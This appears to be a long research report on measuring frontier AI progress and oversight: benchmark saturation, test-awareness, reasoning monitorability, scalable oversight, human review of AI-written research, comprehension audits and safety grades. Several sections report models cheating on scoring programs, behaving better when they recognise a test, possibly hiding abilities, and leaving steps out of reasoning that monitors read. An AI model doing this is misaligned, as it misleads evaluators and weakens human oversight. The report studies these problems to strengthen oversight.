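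Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that length is a good measure of difficulty for very long tasks. Fixing one bug is hard to divide between people, but a month-long software project usually consists of smaller pieces that several people can work on at once. If AI agents could reliably complete 80-hour tasks and pass work to one another, they might make progress on projects of any length. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a large project cleanly is hard. One of Cotra's colleagues suggests measuring how long a team would take, so that an easily divided project doesn't look harder than it is.

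In January 2026, Cotra's middle estimate for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, Cotra expected it to exceed 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. The November reading of 27 hours is closer to the first forecast, but it comes from a new set of tasks.

### How quickly other tests wear out

Most benchmarks report a percentage, so saturation squeezes the scores together near the top. Lee describes this happening to MMLU, a test of general knowledge from 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9% that year, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. After 2024, the leading models all scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much higher than 93% through knowledge alone.

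FrontierMath was much harder. Mathematicians wrote its problems for Epoch AI, and models solved fewer than 2% of them when it came out in November 2024. By September 2026, models had reached 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of AI forecasts, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd had expected faster AI progress than most forecasters did, but he had predicted only 32% by the end of the year.

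Tests of dangerous abilities have also become too easy. In its February 2026 system card (test report) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that the model had saturated the company's cyber evaluations. The model solved nearly all the exercises in Cybench, which come from hacking competitions, when given 30 attempts at each. When Cybench came out in August 2024, the best model solved 17.5% in one attempt without help.

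| Benchmark | Released | Early score | Near-ceiling score | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | September 2020 | 43.9% | 86.4%, March 2023 | 30 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | November 2023 | about 39% | 91.9%, November 2025 | 24 |
| Cybench | August 2024 | 17.5% | nearly 100%, February 2026 | 18 |
| FrontierMath | November 2024 | under 2% | 94%, September 2026 | 22 |

The newer benchmarks neared their ceilings faster, even though FrontierMath started from a much lower score. But four well-known tests are too few to establish a trend, and the result depends on what counts as near the ceiling. Allowing 30 attempts instead of one also makes Cybench look solved sooner. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from early 2025, rose from 13.4% to 44.7% by April 2026, so it was still not near its ceiling after 14 months.

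When models saturate a general knowledge test by scoring near its maximum, companies lose a way to compare their products. With a test of dangerous abilities, they lose a way to show that a model is safe to release. For example, a model that fails simple hacking exercises probably can't break into a well-defended network, but one that passes them all may or may not be able to.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Adding safeguards let the companies continue releasing models without waiting for a better test.

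### The evaluation gap

Harder tasks solve only part of the problem. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between a system's performance in tests before release and in real use. They report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous abilities. They also describe performance as "jagged", meaning that a model may solve an expert mathematics problem but fail to count the objects in a picture. An average score can hide such failures.

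Evidence from ordinary work suggests that tests can also overstate how useful a model is. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of its capabilities index. Epoch's work may be unusually demanding, but it is the kind of work that a high score on the index might lead an employer to expect from a model.

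Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a broader comparison using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He converts each model's score on Epoch's index into a time horizon at an 80% success rate. This benchmark-based horizon was 33 times the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times the one Google found. A horizon of five and a half hours on benchmark tasks would correspond to about ten minutes at OpenAI.

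These large ratios don't directly measure the evaluation gap. The benchmark horizons are estimated from an index, not measured on METR's tasks. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. If 15% were, a model would need to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Real work also depends on conversations and background knowledge that a model may not have access to, so a low success rate can reflect missing information as well as limited ability.

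Loopholes can inflate a test score. An agent that changes the scoring program may pass a task without doing the work. METR uses other models, keyword searches and human reviewers to look for such cases, and rescores them. Without these checks, a model that got better at cheating would appear more capable. But a model can also hide an ability or a harmful tendency during a test, which would make it look less dangerous than it is. Because scores can be too high or too low, evaluators can't correct the evaluation gap by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

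### What a good score means when a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers can measure it by asking the model directly, by checking whether it mentions a test in its written reasoning, or by looking for a related pattern in its activations. These methods measure different things, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or may correctly identify a test when asked without having considered the possibility beforehand.

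In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) directly asked models to estimate how likely each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts was to be a test. The samples came from 61 datasets and included both tests and real use. They scored the models by the chance that a randomly chosen test received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen real interaction, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, well above chance but below people's 0.92.

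Larger models appear to represent the difference between testing and deployment more clearly. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) examined the activations of 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. Evaluation awareness rose with size along a power law, meaning that each doubling of the number of parameters multiplied the measure by the same factor. This is evidence of how well researchers could read the difference from a model's activations, but it doesn't show how often the model used that information to change its behaviour.

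How often a model writes that it may be in a test depends heavily on the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility in about 13% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit in 2025. In the blackmail scenario that researchers later used with the J-lens, the figure was 71%. An implausible scenario is easier to recognise as a test, so comparing generations of models requires giving them all the same tests. Even then, a newer model could have seen descriptions of those tests during training.

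Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it doesn't recognise a test and never misbehaves when it does. If it recognises 20% of tests, evaluators will see misbehaviour in 8% of all tests. If the next model has the same tendency but recognises 80% of tests, evaluators will see misbehaviour in only 2%. The measured rate falls fourfold although the new model behaves no better in real use.

A perfect record is also weaker evidence when the model may have recognized the test. Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of its 180 runs. If all the runs were informative, a model that attempted blackmail more than about 1.7% of the time would be unlikely to produce this result. If only the roughly 52 runs (29%) that didn't mention a test were informative, that limit would rise to about 5.6%. The model may also have recognized the test in some of those 52 runs without writing it down.

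Suppressing a model's internal patterns related to testing, as in the J-lens research, can reveal more about its hidden tendencies than the original test score, but it can also disturb other parts of the model. A more realistic test avoids this problem but is harder to build. Developers can also compare test results with behaviour in real use, if they can detect misbehaviour there.

Bad test results are still useful because they reveal problems, such as a model that deceives its supervisor even when it recognises the test. Good results used to be evidence that a model would behave well, but they may now show only that it can behave well when it thinks someone is watching. As models get better at recognising tests, companies need more evidence to justify the same confidence.

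### Whether people can still follow a model's reasoning

A monitor, often another AI model, can read a model's written reasoning and actions as it works and flag suspicious cases for people. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how, before GPT-5's release, an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating. Because outside testers can't check everything themselves, METR also asked OpenAI questions about whether its results might be misleading.

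Monitoring a model's reasoning works only if the reasoning contains the information the monitor needs. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether it does, using cases with known answers. In one kind of test, they changed the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor had to tell from the model's reasoning whether the change affected the model's answer. In other tests, the monitor had to identify the method the model used or a property of its final work, such as whether it contained a deliberate flaw.

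Their main score multiplies two success rates:

monitorability score = share of bad cases caught × share of harmless cases cleared

A monitor that catches 90% of bad cases and clears 95% of harmless ones scores 0.855 (0.90 × 0.95). One that flags everything scores zero because it clears no harmless cases. The score depends on the monitor as well as the model, because a stronger monitor may notice a clue that a weaker one misses. To compare two models, researchers therefore have to use the same monitor and test cases.

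In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) also used hints. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. This is a demanding test of whether the reasoning is complete, but it may understate how useful monitoring is for complicated tasks. A model can follow a simple hint without writing about it, but it may need to write down several intermediate steps to carry out a long plan.

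Companies can check how much a monitor might miss by testing what a model can do without written reasoning. If the model can't solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, a monitor can probably read the steps that a successful solution depends on. If it can, the important steps may all happen in its activations. Ryan Greenblatt's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (2025) estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, without writing any reasoning, could solve half of the maths problems that take people about 3.5 minutes. The length of problem that models could solve at this success rate had been doubling about every nine months.

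That is much slower than the growth of METR's overall horizon, which suggests that models were still relying heavily on written reasoning for longer work. The two measures use different tasks, so the comparison is rough. Short problems can also involve harmful behavior, since a few minutes of reasoning could be enough to decide to cheat, even if carrying out a complicated plan would require many written steps.

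Monitorability has to be measured again for each generation, as recent models show. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and Claude Mythos 5.2 solves more problems without written reasoning. Both changes reduce what a monitor can learn from the text. They don't prove that either model is hiding anything, since a model may leave out a step because it doesn't need to write it down.

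Guan and colleagues, however, found that models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer, and that the reinforcement learning in their study didn't substantially reduce monitorability. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could sometimes match a larger model's performance while being easier to monitor, though the company would pay for more computing power each time it used the model. Developers can therefore preserve some monitorability through how they build and run a model, even if the most capable option is harder to monitor.

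### How supervision changes as the skill gap grows

Monitoring also depends on the monitor's ability. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Engels, Baek and colleagues, measured how the chance of successful supervision changes when the supervised system is more capable than its supervisor. It used Elo ratings, which come from chess and turn a difference in skill into an expected chance of winning:

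chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R − S) ÷ 400))

Here S is the supervisor's rating on an oversight task and R is the supervised system's. The supervisor has a 50% chance of succeeding if the ratings are equal, and about a 9% chance if the supervised system is 400 points ahead.

The researchers distinguished these oversight ratings from general Elo ratings, which measure a model's overall ability. For each side, they fitted a line relating oversight rating to general rating. The line is flat at both ends, where a model is either too weak to do the task or so strong that extra ability no longer helps. The slope in between is the number of oversight points a model gains for each point of general ability.

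For illustration, suppose a supervisor and the system it supervises each gain 0.8 points of oversight skill per general point and would be evenly matched at the same general level. If the supervised system leads by 400 general points, it leads by 320 in oversight skill, and the supervisor has a 13.7% chance of success. Now suppose both improve by another 400 general points, but the supervisor gains only 0.5 points of oversight skill per general point during this improvement. The general gap is still 400, but the oversight gap widens to 440 and the supervisor's chance falls to 7.4%.

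One proposed solution is to supervise in stages: a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Smaller gaps make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. With both slopes at 0.8 and no other advantage for the supervisor, two 200-point stages each have a 28.5% chance of success, and the chance that both succeed is 8.1%, compared with 13.7% for a single 400-point stage. Staging helps only if the supervisor has enough of an advantage at each stage to offset the added chances of failure.

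Engels and colleagues estimated how staged supervision would work in four games at a general gap of 400 points.

| Oversight game | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game about identifying hidden opponents | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code, which involves finding planted flaws | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fell further for stronger systems. Debate did much better than the other games, so a skill gap that is manageable for one kind of supervision can be far too large for another. These results come from simplified games with models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't estimate the chance of controlling a real system. A company could also give a less capable supervisor more time, more information or the power to block an action.

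Researchers also study ways to limit the damage a model could do when its supervisors can't be sure of its intentions. In its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), METR set out to find scaling laws for automated monitors. Such laws could show how much more capable a monitor must become to catch the same share of misbehaviour in a stronger model, and how much of the monitor's work people would still need to check.

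## Human understanding of research done by AI

AI systems now do much of the work of building new AI systems, including writing code, running experiments and analysing results. Researchers give the instructions and decide whether to accept the outcome. A researcher can approve good work without understanding it, so a company could improve its models quickly while its staff understood less and less of the research behind them.

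### The oversight gap

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, set out what companies would need to measure to find out whether this is happening. Oversight demand is how much oversight the research needs. Oversight capacity is how much an organisation could provide, given its staff's expertise and time and its monitoring tools. What matters most is the oversight gap:

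oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

Capacity isn't in the formula because an organisation may not use all of it. Suppose AI agents produce 100 changes a week that need careful review. The team has time to review 70 but reviews only 40 because of a coming deadline. The gap is 60 changes. Hiring another reviewer raises capacity, but the gap stays at 60 if the team still reviews only 40. If the agents double their output and the team still reviews 40, the gap grows to 160.

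Automation can also shrink the gap. Agents can take over routine coding and leave people more time for checking. Agents produce detailed logs, and a company can monitor agents continuously, which human employees wouldn't accept. AI tools can help with the checking, and better models may make fewer mistakes. But agents produce more work to check, and some of it may be harder to understand. Researchers who stop writing code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors, and companies may employ fewer researchers.

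Losing sight of some details isn't always a problem. Chan and colleagues compare AI agents to high-level programming languages, which let people write complex software without writing the processor's instructions themselves. The comparison has limits, because the program that translates a high-level language follows fixed rules and rarely makes mistakes, while an agent has to interpret what a person wants and may get it wrong.

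### Five ways to measure it

Of the fourteen metrics that Chan and colleagues propose, five bear most directly on whether understanding keeps pace with capability.

| Metric | What it could show | Feasibility | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI performance on safety and capability research tasks | Which kind of research AI could speed up more | High | Tests leave out much of real research, and most cover software engineering |
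| Staff estimates of productivity gains, by team | Whether safety teams gain as much from AI as other teams | High | Estimates are subjective |
| Researchers' time spent on oversight | How much checking people do | Moderate | Hours don't show how well people check |
| Defects in AI-generated work, by level of review | How often mistakes get past review | Low to moderate | People miss defects and disagree about what counts as one |
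| Number of researchers, by team | How many people could do the checking | Moderate to high | Headcount changes for many other reasons |

The first two metrics compare how much AI helps each kind of research. Chan and colleagues suspect that safety research may be harder to speed up because its success is harder to measure, especially if models hide their misbehaviour. Staff surveys are cheap to run, but researchers may stop noticing AI help once they get used to it, or leave out tasks they no longer think of as part of their job.

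A measure of oversight time should account for how much work is being overseen. If a researcher doubles the hours spent on review while agents produce eight times as much code, each line gets a quarter as much review time as before. Software could record these hours by classifying what is on researchers' screens, though they may object to being watched.

Defect records come closest to measuring the gap between AI capability and human understanding. For each piece of AI-generated work, a company would record who or what reviewed it, what went wrong and when someone noticed. But companies can record only the defects they find, so a company that checks less may record fewer. Teams may also review their riskiest work most closely, which would make close review look ineffective. Thoroughly reviewing a random sample of work would reduce both problems.

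Headcount is easier to measure but harder to interpret, because a company may keep hiring researchers when AI makes each one more productive. People tend to become more valuable until machines can do the whole job. Chan and colleagues also propose testing whether a company's oversight would catch an AI system that tried to subvert its research.

### What companies now publish

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. According to IT之家, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents. Claude then investigated how staff had carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated each kind was on a six-level scale. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, but none of it was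 fully autonomous.

On this scale, AI leads a task if it does most of the work from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that the person doesn't have to understand the result. The 26% therefore measures what Claude does, whether or not anyone can explain the work afterwards.

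Anthropic also published figures on how it monitors its agents. In August, an automated system checked more than a billion agent decisions before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000. A second system examines work afterward and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. Human reviewers see about 50 of these, or one in 2,000. That may be enough to catch the worst cases if the system ranks them well, but the published figures don't show how many serious problems are among the rest.

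Anthropic's earlier *When AI builds itself* indicates how much work people have to keep up with. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

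The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. This is an example of Amdahl's law: when one step of a process speeds up, the other steps limit the total speed. If writing a change takes eight hours and reviewing it takes two, even instant writing makes the job only five times as fast. To go any faster, Anthropic has to speed up review, give it to AI or do less of it.

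Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed code change. The company estimates that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Automated review can make code safer, but it doesn't by itself help engineers understand that code.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people worked. An hour of agent time isn't equivalent to an hour of a researcher's work, so the ratio doesn't measure the share of research done by agents. High-level planning still made up very little of what the agents produced.

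OpenAI also found that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Researchers had become less likely to ask colleagues for technical help, and one team stopped holding its help sessions because so few people came. This may be because agents solved the problems faster. But the sessions also helped researchers learn how each other's systems worked, and OpenAI didn't measure whether that knowledge still spreads.

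Bodkin and colleagues consider the intervention rate the closest of these measures to human understanding, but it is still a poor substitute. A researcher may step in after reading the code carefully or just because a test failed. A falling rate could mean that agents need less help or that people have stopped looking closely. Neither company has said at what level any of its metrics would trigger limits on its research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) suggests one trigger for policymakers, though it also concerns automation rather than understanding. They should revise plans that assume slow progress if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, according to the paper.

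Some staff at AI companies have described this problem. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These remarks show that some people at both companies have lost track of their work, but they don't show how many.

A team from METR, an outside evaluator, spent 11 weeks assessing Anthropic, mainly to measure the pace of its progress. The team interviewed roughly 15 employees and found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Readers can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping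 other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk teams. They could also test what the staff understand, if that became part of their job.

### Code review in open-source projects

Companies keep their code private, so Bodkin and colleagues studied public AI projects, using data from 2,135 code repositories belonging to 224 organisations. In these projects, a programmer proposes a change, and others can review it and comment on particular lines before it becomes part of the code. The researchers compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents left detectable traces, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026.

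The researchers measured the output of 337 regular contributors, defined as project members who submitted at least five changes in each of the four quarters studied and averaged at least ten per quarter. The median amount of code they submitted rose by 183%, from about 6,300 lines in the first quarter of 2024 to 17,700 in the second quarter of 2026. The increase was 202% among contributors with detectable AI use and 132% among the others, some of whom probably used AI too, because many tools leave no trace.

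The definition and the table on human review both exclude "fleet operators", 42 accounts that each had at least 300 changes accepted in a single quarter. The table's last two rows come from dividing the study's totals.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted changes that another person reviewed | 77.5% | 78.8% | 71.2% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
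| Lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

People still reviewed nearly 80% of changes with no detected AI use, about the same share as before. But comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the early 2024 rate for those changes and to 36% for AI-assisted ones. Bodkin and colleagues see this as a sign that reviewers are paying less attention.

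Much of the fall comes from changes getting larger. The average reviewed change grew by 65% where the researchers detected no AI and more than doubled where they did, while comments per change fell by only about a quarter. Larger changes account for roughly two-thirds of the fall in the first group and three-quarters in the second. This doesn't show that reviewers were equally thorough, because a longer change usually takes more effort to understand. However, the study counted program-generated files, which reviewers often have no reason to read.

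Fewer comments could also mean better code, if AI tools fix simple mistakes before a person sees it. Some discussion may have moved to calls or chat, and a reviewer who doesn't understand a line can now ask an AI model instead of the author. The study counted only human comments on particular lines, so it can't distinguish these possibilities from inattention.

A change in the mix of projects is a less likely explanation. The number of repositories in the data more than doubled between early 2024 and mid-2026, but comments fell by similar amounts in the 332 repositories that were active throughout. The timing also suggests that AI played a part. Between October 2025 and June 2026, the comment rate for changes with no detected AI fell from 72% to 46% of its early level, while detectable AI use rose from about 3% to 17% of submitted changes. But the study has no data for the eighteen months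 before October 2025, so it can't show when the decline began.

The clearest result is that reviewers have much more code to read. In June 2026, they wrote about twice as many comments as in an average month of early 2024, but on nearly five times as much code. Some of the added load came from fleet operators, accounts that the researchers defined by volume without checking whether they used AI. These accounts' share of accepted changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2%, while the share of their changes that another person reviewed fell from about half to 20%. In the second quarter of 2026, about 17,000 of their changes went in without such a review. In the repositories active throughout, however, people still reviewed 44% of fleet operators' changes in June.

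Fewer comments per line are good evidence that human review is stretched, but weak evidence that people understand less. Bodkin and colleagues warn that a change in such a metric doesn't prove poor comprehension, and that a stable metric doesn't prove good comprehension. Defect records would help show why reviewers comment less. If the reason is better code, reviewers should also find fewer defects per line later.

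### Experiments on learning with AI

Randomised experiments can test more directly whether using AI reduces understanding, because they assign access to AI at random. Bodkin and colleagues cite *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), which reports experiments on developers learning an unfamiliar programming library (a collection of ready-made code). Using AI impaired the developers' understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, and it didn't make them significantly faster on average.

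Checking an agent's work requires reading and debugging skills, so these results support the concern behind the code-review study. They don't show that experienced researchers lose skills they already have. A senior engineer who has worked on a system for years may be able to delegate a change and still understand it. But AI research keeps producing new systems to learn, and new employees have to learn the old ones. Anthropic raised a similar concern about maintaining technical expertise after studying its own staff, when Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were the most capable models available.

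The lack of a significant speed-up seems to conflict with the large gains that Anthropic's staff reported, but the developers in the experiments were learning something new, while the staff estimated their output on their usual kinds of projects. AI may therefore make experts much faster at familiar work while making it harder for others to become experts.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly, with an examination like the oral defence of a doctoral thesis. In this comprehension audit, independent technical experts choose a piece of research and question the people responsible for it. This might be an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models. It can include hundreds of code changes, and whoever directed the work is responsible for all of it, no matter how much AI did.

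The auditors first study the code, results and records without telling the team. They then call a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes at short notice. Team members may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They have to show that they already understood the work when they approved it.

The team needs a thorough understanding of the design, how the code behaves and why they made their main decisions, but only good familiarity with the findings and the analysis of results. Nobody has to explain a model's internals or the root causes of its behaviour beyond what the industry generally understands, so a team could pass after training a model whose deception no one can explain.

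For each important aspect of the work, at least one person must be able to answer questions. The possible grades are pass, conditional pass and fail. A team with gaps only in less important areas gets a conditional pass and a deadline for fixing them. One critical gap is enough for a fail, and the company must then pause any release that depends on the work, including internal use, until the team has fixed the problem. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's right to release systems and require it to withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal.

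Two fictional cases show what separates a pass from a fail. In one, a team has built a program that tests many versions of a model and automatically promotes the best. The team leader explains the design well and says the program leaves out any test run that stops early. In fact, it fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. The team fails because nobody on it knows whether this has happened. In the other case, an engineer reruns a test after an odd result and can't justify discarding the first run. This is poor science, but the engineer knows what happened and what remains unexplained, so the team passes with advice to be more rigorous.

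Auditors would examine only a sample of the work. If a share f of all pieces would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At 5%, the same chance takes 90 audits, so auditors would also look for warning signs such as a sudden rise in a team's output.

The share of audits that teams pass could also be an outcome indicator of understanding, but this would take many more audits. If four out of 17 teams failed, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 50%. Reliably detecting a fall in the failure rate from 25% to 12.5% would take about 150 random audits before the fall and 150 after. Auditors would also have to keep their standards constant as the research became more complicated.

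### Objections to the audits

One objection is that it's unreasonable to demand understanding of systems that nobody fully understands. Regulators examine nuclear plant operators, but the principles behind a nuclear plant are well known. Bodkin and colleagues reply that their audit excludes model internals and covers only what good researchers have always been able to explain about their own work. The audit is therefore feasible, but it omits some of the most important things people don't know about AI.

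Some critics may doubt that people need to understand the work if AI systems can check one another. Bodkin and colleagues would require human understanding until companies have strong evidence that automated checking is safe. Their case would be stronger with evidence that teams who understand their work release fewer dangerous flaws. Earlier research they cite found that code reviewed by more people had fewer defects after release, but that research predates coding agents.

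Auditors may also go easy on a company that pays them or controls their access. It would help to have a regulator choose the auditors, or an independent board supervise them. Staff might cram for the meeting, which is why the notice is short and the auditors ask follow-up questions. Results wouldn't count in performance reviews, to keep companies from blaming individuals. Fear of competitors is harder to deal with, because a company that pauses a release may fall behind one that doesn't. Bodkin and colleagues think the best answer is a legal requirement that applies to every leading company.

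They say they know of no published safety regime that makes continued development depend on staff showing that they understand what they are building. In November, after their paper appeared, OpenAI's Pachocki proposed limits that come close, because these also make further progress depend on understanding. But a company could meet those limits with good monitoring tools even if its researchers couldn't explain the code their agents had written.

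Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at a leading AI company. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot of 22 audits, without binding consequences. It would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the time needed to train the auditors and set up their access. The pilot would test, among other things, whether two auditors grading separately agree at least 90% of the time. If the auditors found no gaps in understanding, the pilot couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the audit had missed what they didn't know.

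## Expert surveys, graded scorecards and dated targets

A comprehension audit would have experts judge one piece of research at a time. Other experts already judge whole companies, or the whole field. They can assess things that no test score captures, such as whether a company's safety plan is credible. But their verdicts depend on who they are, what they are asked and what they stand to gain.

### The AI Safety Index

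The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six domains. One domain, existential safety, covers preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and it hopes the grades will put reputational pressure on companies.

For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a questionnaire, which five of the nine answered. Seven outside experts, all volunteers, then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers (A is 4.0, B is 3.0, C+ is 2.3), averaged the experts' grades within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

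The table covers three of the four editions. The 2024 grades come from *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes IEEE Spectrum and gives exact grades only for Anthropic and Meta.

| Company | November 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 | July 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ | C | 2.28 |
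| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | F | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D+ or lower | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | F | 0.33 |

The last two editions are fairly comparable, since 35 of the 37 indicators stayed the same and the panel gained only one new member, but small changes in method can still move a grade. OpenAI's 2.28 is 0.02 short of a C+, and the institute calls it a C+ in one place in its text. If five experts graded each domain, one expert raising a single domain grade from C to C+ would add 0.01 to the overall score, so two such changes would return OpenAI to its earlier C+.

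The two new indicators, on serious incidents and military use, could have a larger effect. Suppose a company deserved a C on the seven older indicators in that domain and an F on the new ones. If the experts weighted all nine equally, adding the new ones would lower its overall score by about 0.07 even though its behaviour hadn't changed.

Disclosure affects the grades too. xAI answered the questionnaire for earlier editions but not for this one, and its grade fell from D to F. The indicators include answering the questionnaire and endorsing a statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor practice from poor disclosure, and that it can't verify what companies report.

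A steady grade is harder to interpret. Anthropic got a C+ in both December and July, while its models became much more capable. The experts graded companies against absolute standards rather than against one another, but the institute doesn't specify whether a company with more capable models needs better safety practices to earn the same grade. If it does, Anthropic's practices roughly kept pace with its models' capabilities, and if it doesn't, they didn't improve.

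The grades also cover much more than understanding. The indicators closest to understanding concern tests for dangerous capabilities, outside review and technical safety research. In risk assessment, the three leading companies each got a C+. The experts found that almost no company had its safety evaluations independently reviewed, and that none had run controlled trials of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm. In existential safety, no company scored above D+. One expert criticised reliance on interpretability because "detection is not prevention". That objection is fair in a safety index, but grading on that basis means a company could learn to detect every dangerous tendency in its models and still get a poor grade.

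### Stanford's AI Index

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) reviews the state of AI every year. Its *AI Index Report 2026* concludes that benchmarking of responsible AI is increasing but not keeping up with AI's progress and use. "Responsible AI" is a broad term that includes safety, fairness, privacy and environmental impact.

The main evidence is a comparison of which benchmark results developers publish. HAI's staff chose nine capability benchmarks and nine responsible-AI benchmarks, then checked which results had been reported for seven well-known models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Developers had reported 36 of the 63 possible capability results but only five of the 63 responsible-AI results, three of them for Opus 4.5.

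This large difference in reporting may not reflect an equally large difference in testing, since HAI notes that companies also run their own safety tests, which outsiders can't easily compare. The choice of benchmarks also matters. The responsible-AI list includes Cybench, which models had nearly saturated by early 2026, and WMDP, on which more capable models tend to look less safe. Filling in every blank would make companies easier to compare, but it wouldn't necessarily show that anyone understood the models better.

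HAI also reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Human editors decide which cases to include, and they rely heavily on English-language media. The 55% rise is not adjusted for how much people used AI. If use doubled in that time, incidents per use fell by about 22%.

Transparency got worse in 2025 on the measure HAI cites, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers launched. The average company score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Outsiders can study a model only as far as its developer lets them, so the drop is a warning about public understanding in particular. A company's own researchers may have learned more over the same period.

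In a survey of business leaders by HAI and McKinsey, the share of organisations with no responsible-AI policies fell from 24% to 11% in a year, but the share rating their response to AI incidents as "excellent" also fell, from 28% to 18%. Having a policy is closer to an input than an outcome, and the leaders were rating their own organisations. For explainability, the topic nearest to interpretability, HAI found that the standardised data needed to track progress doesn't exist.

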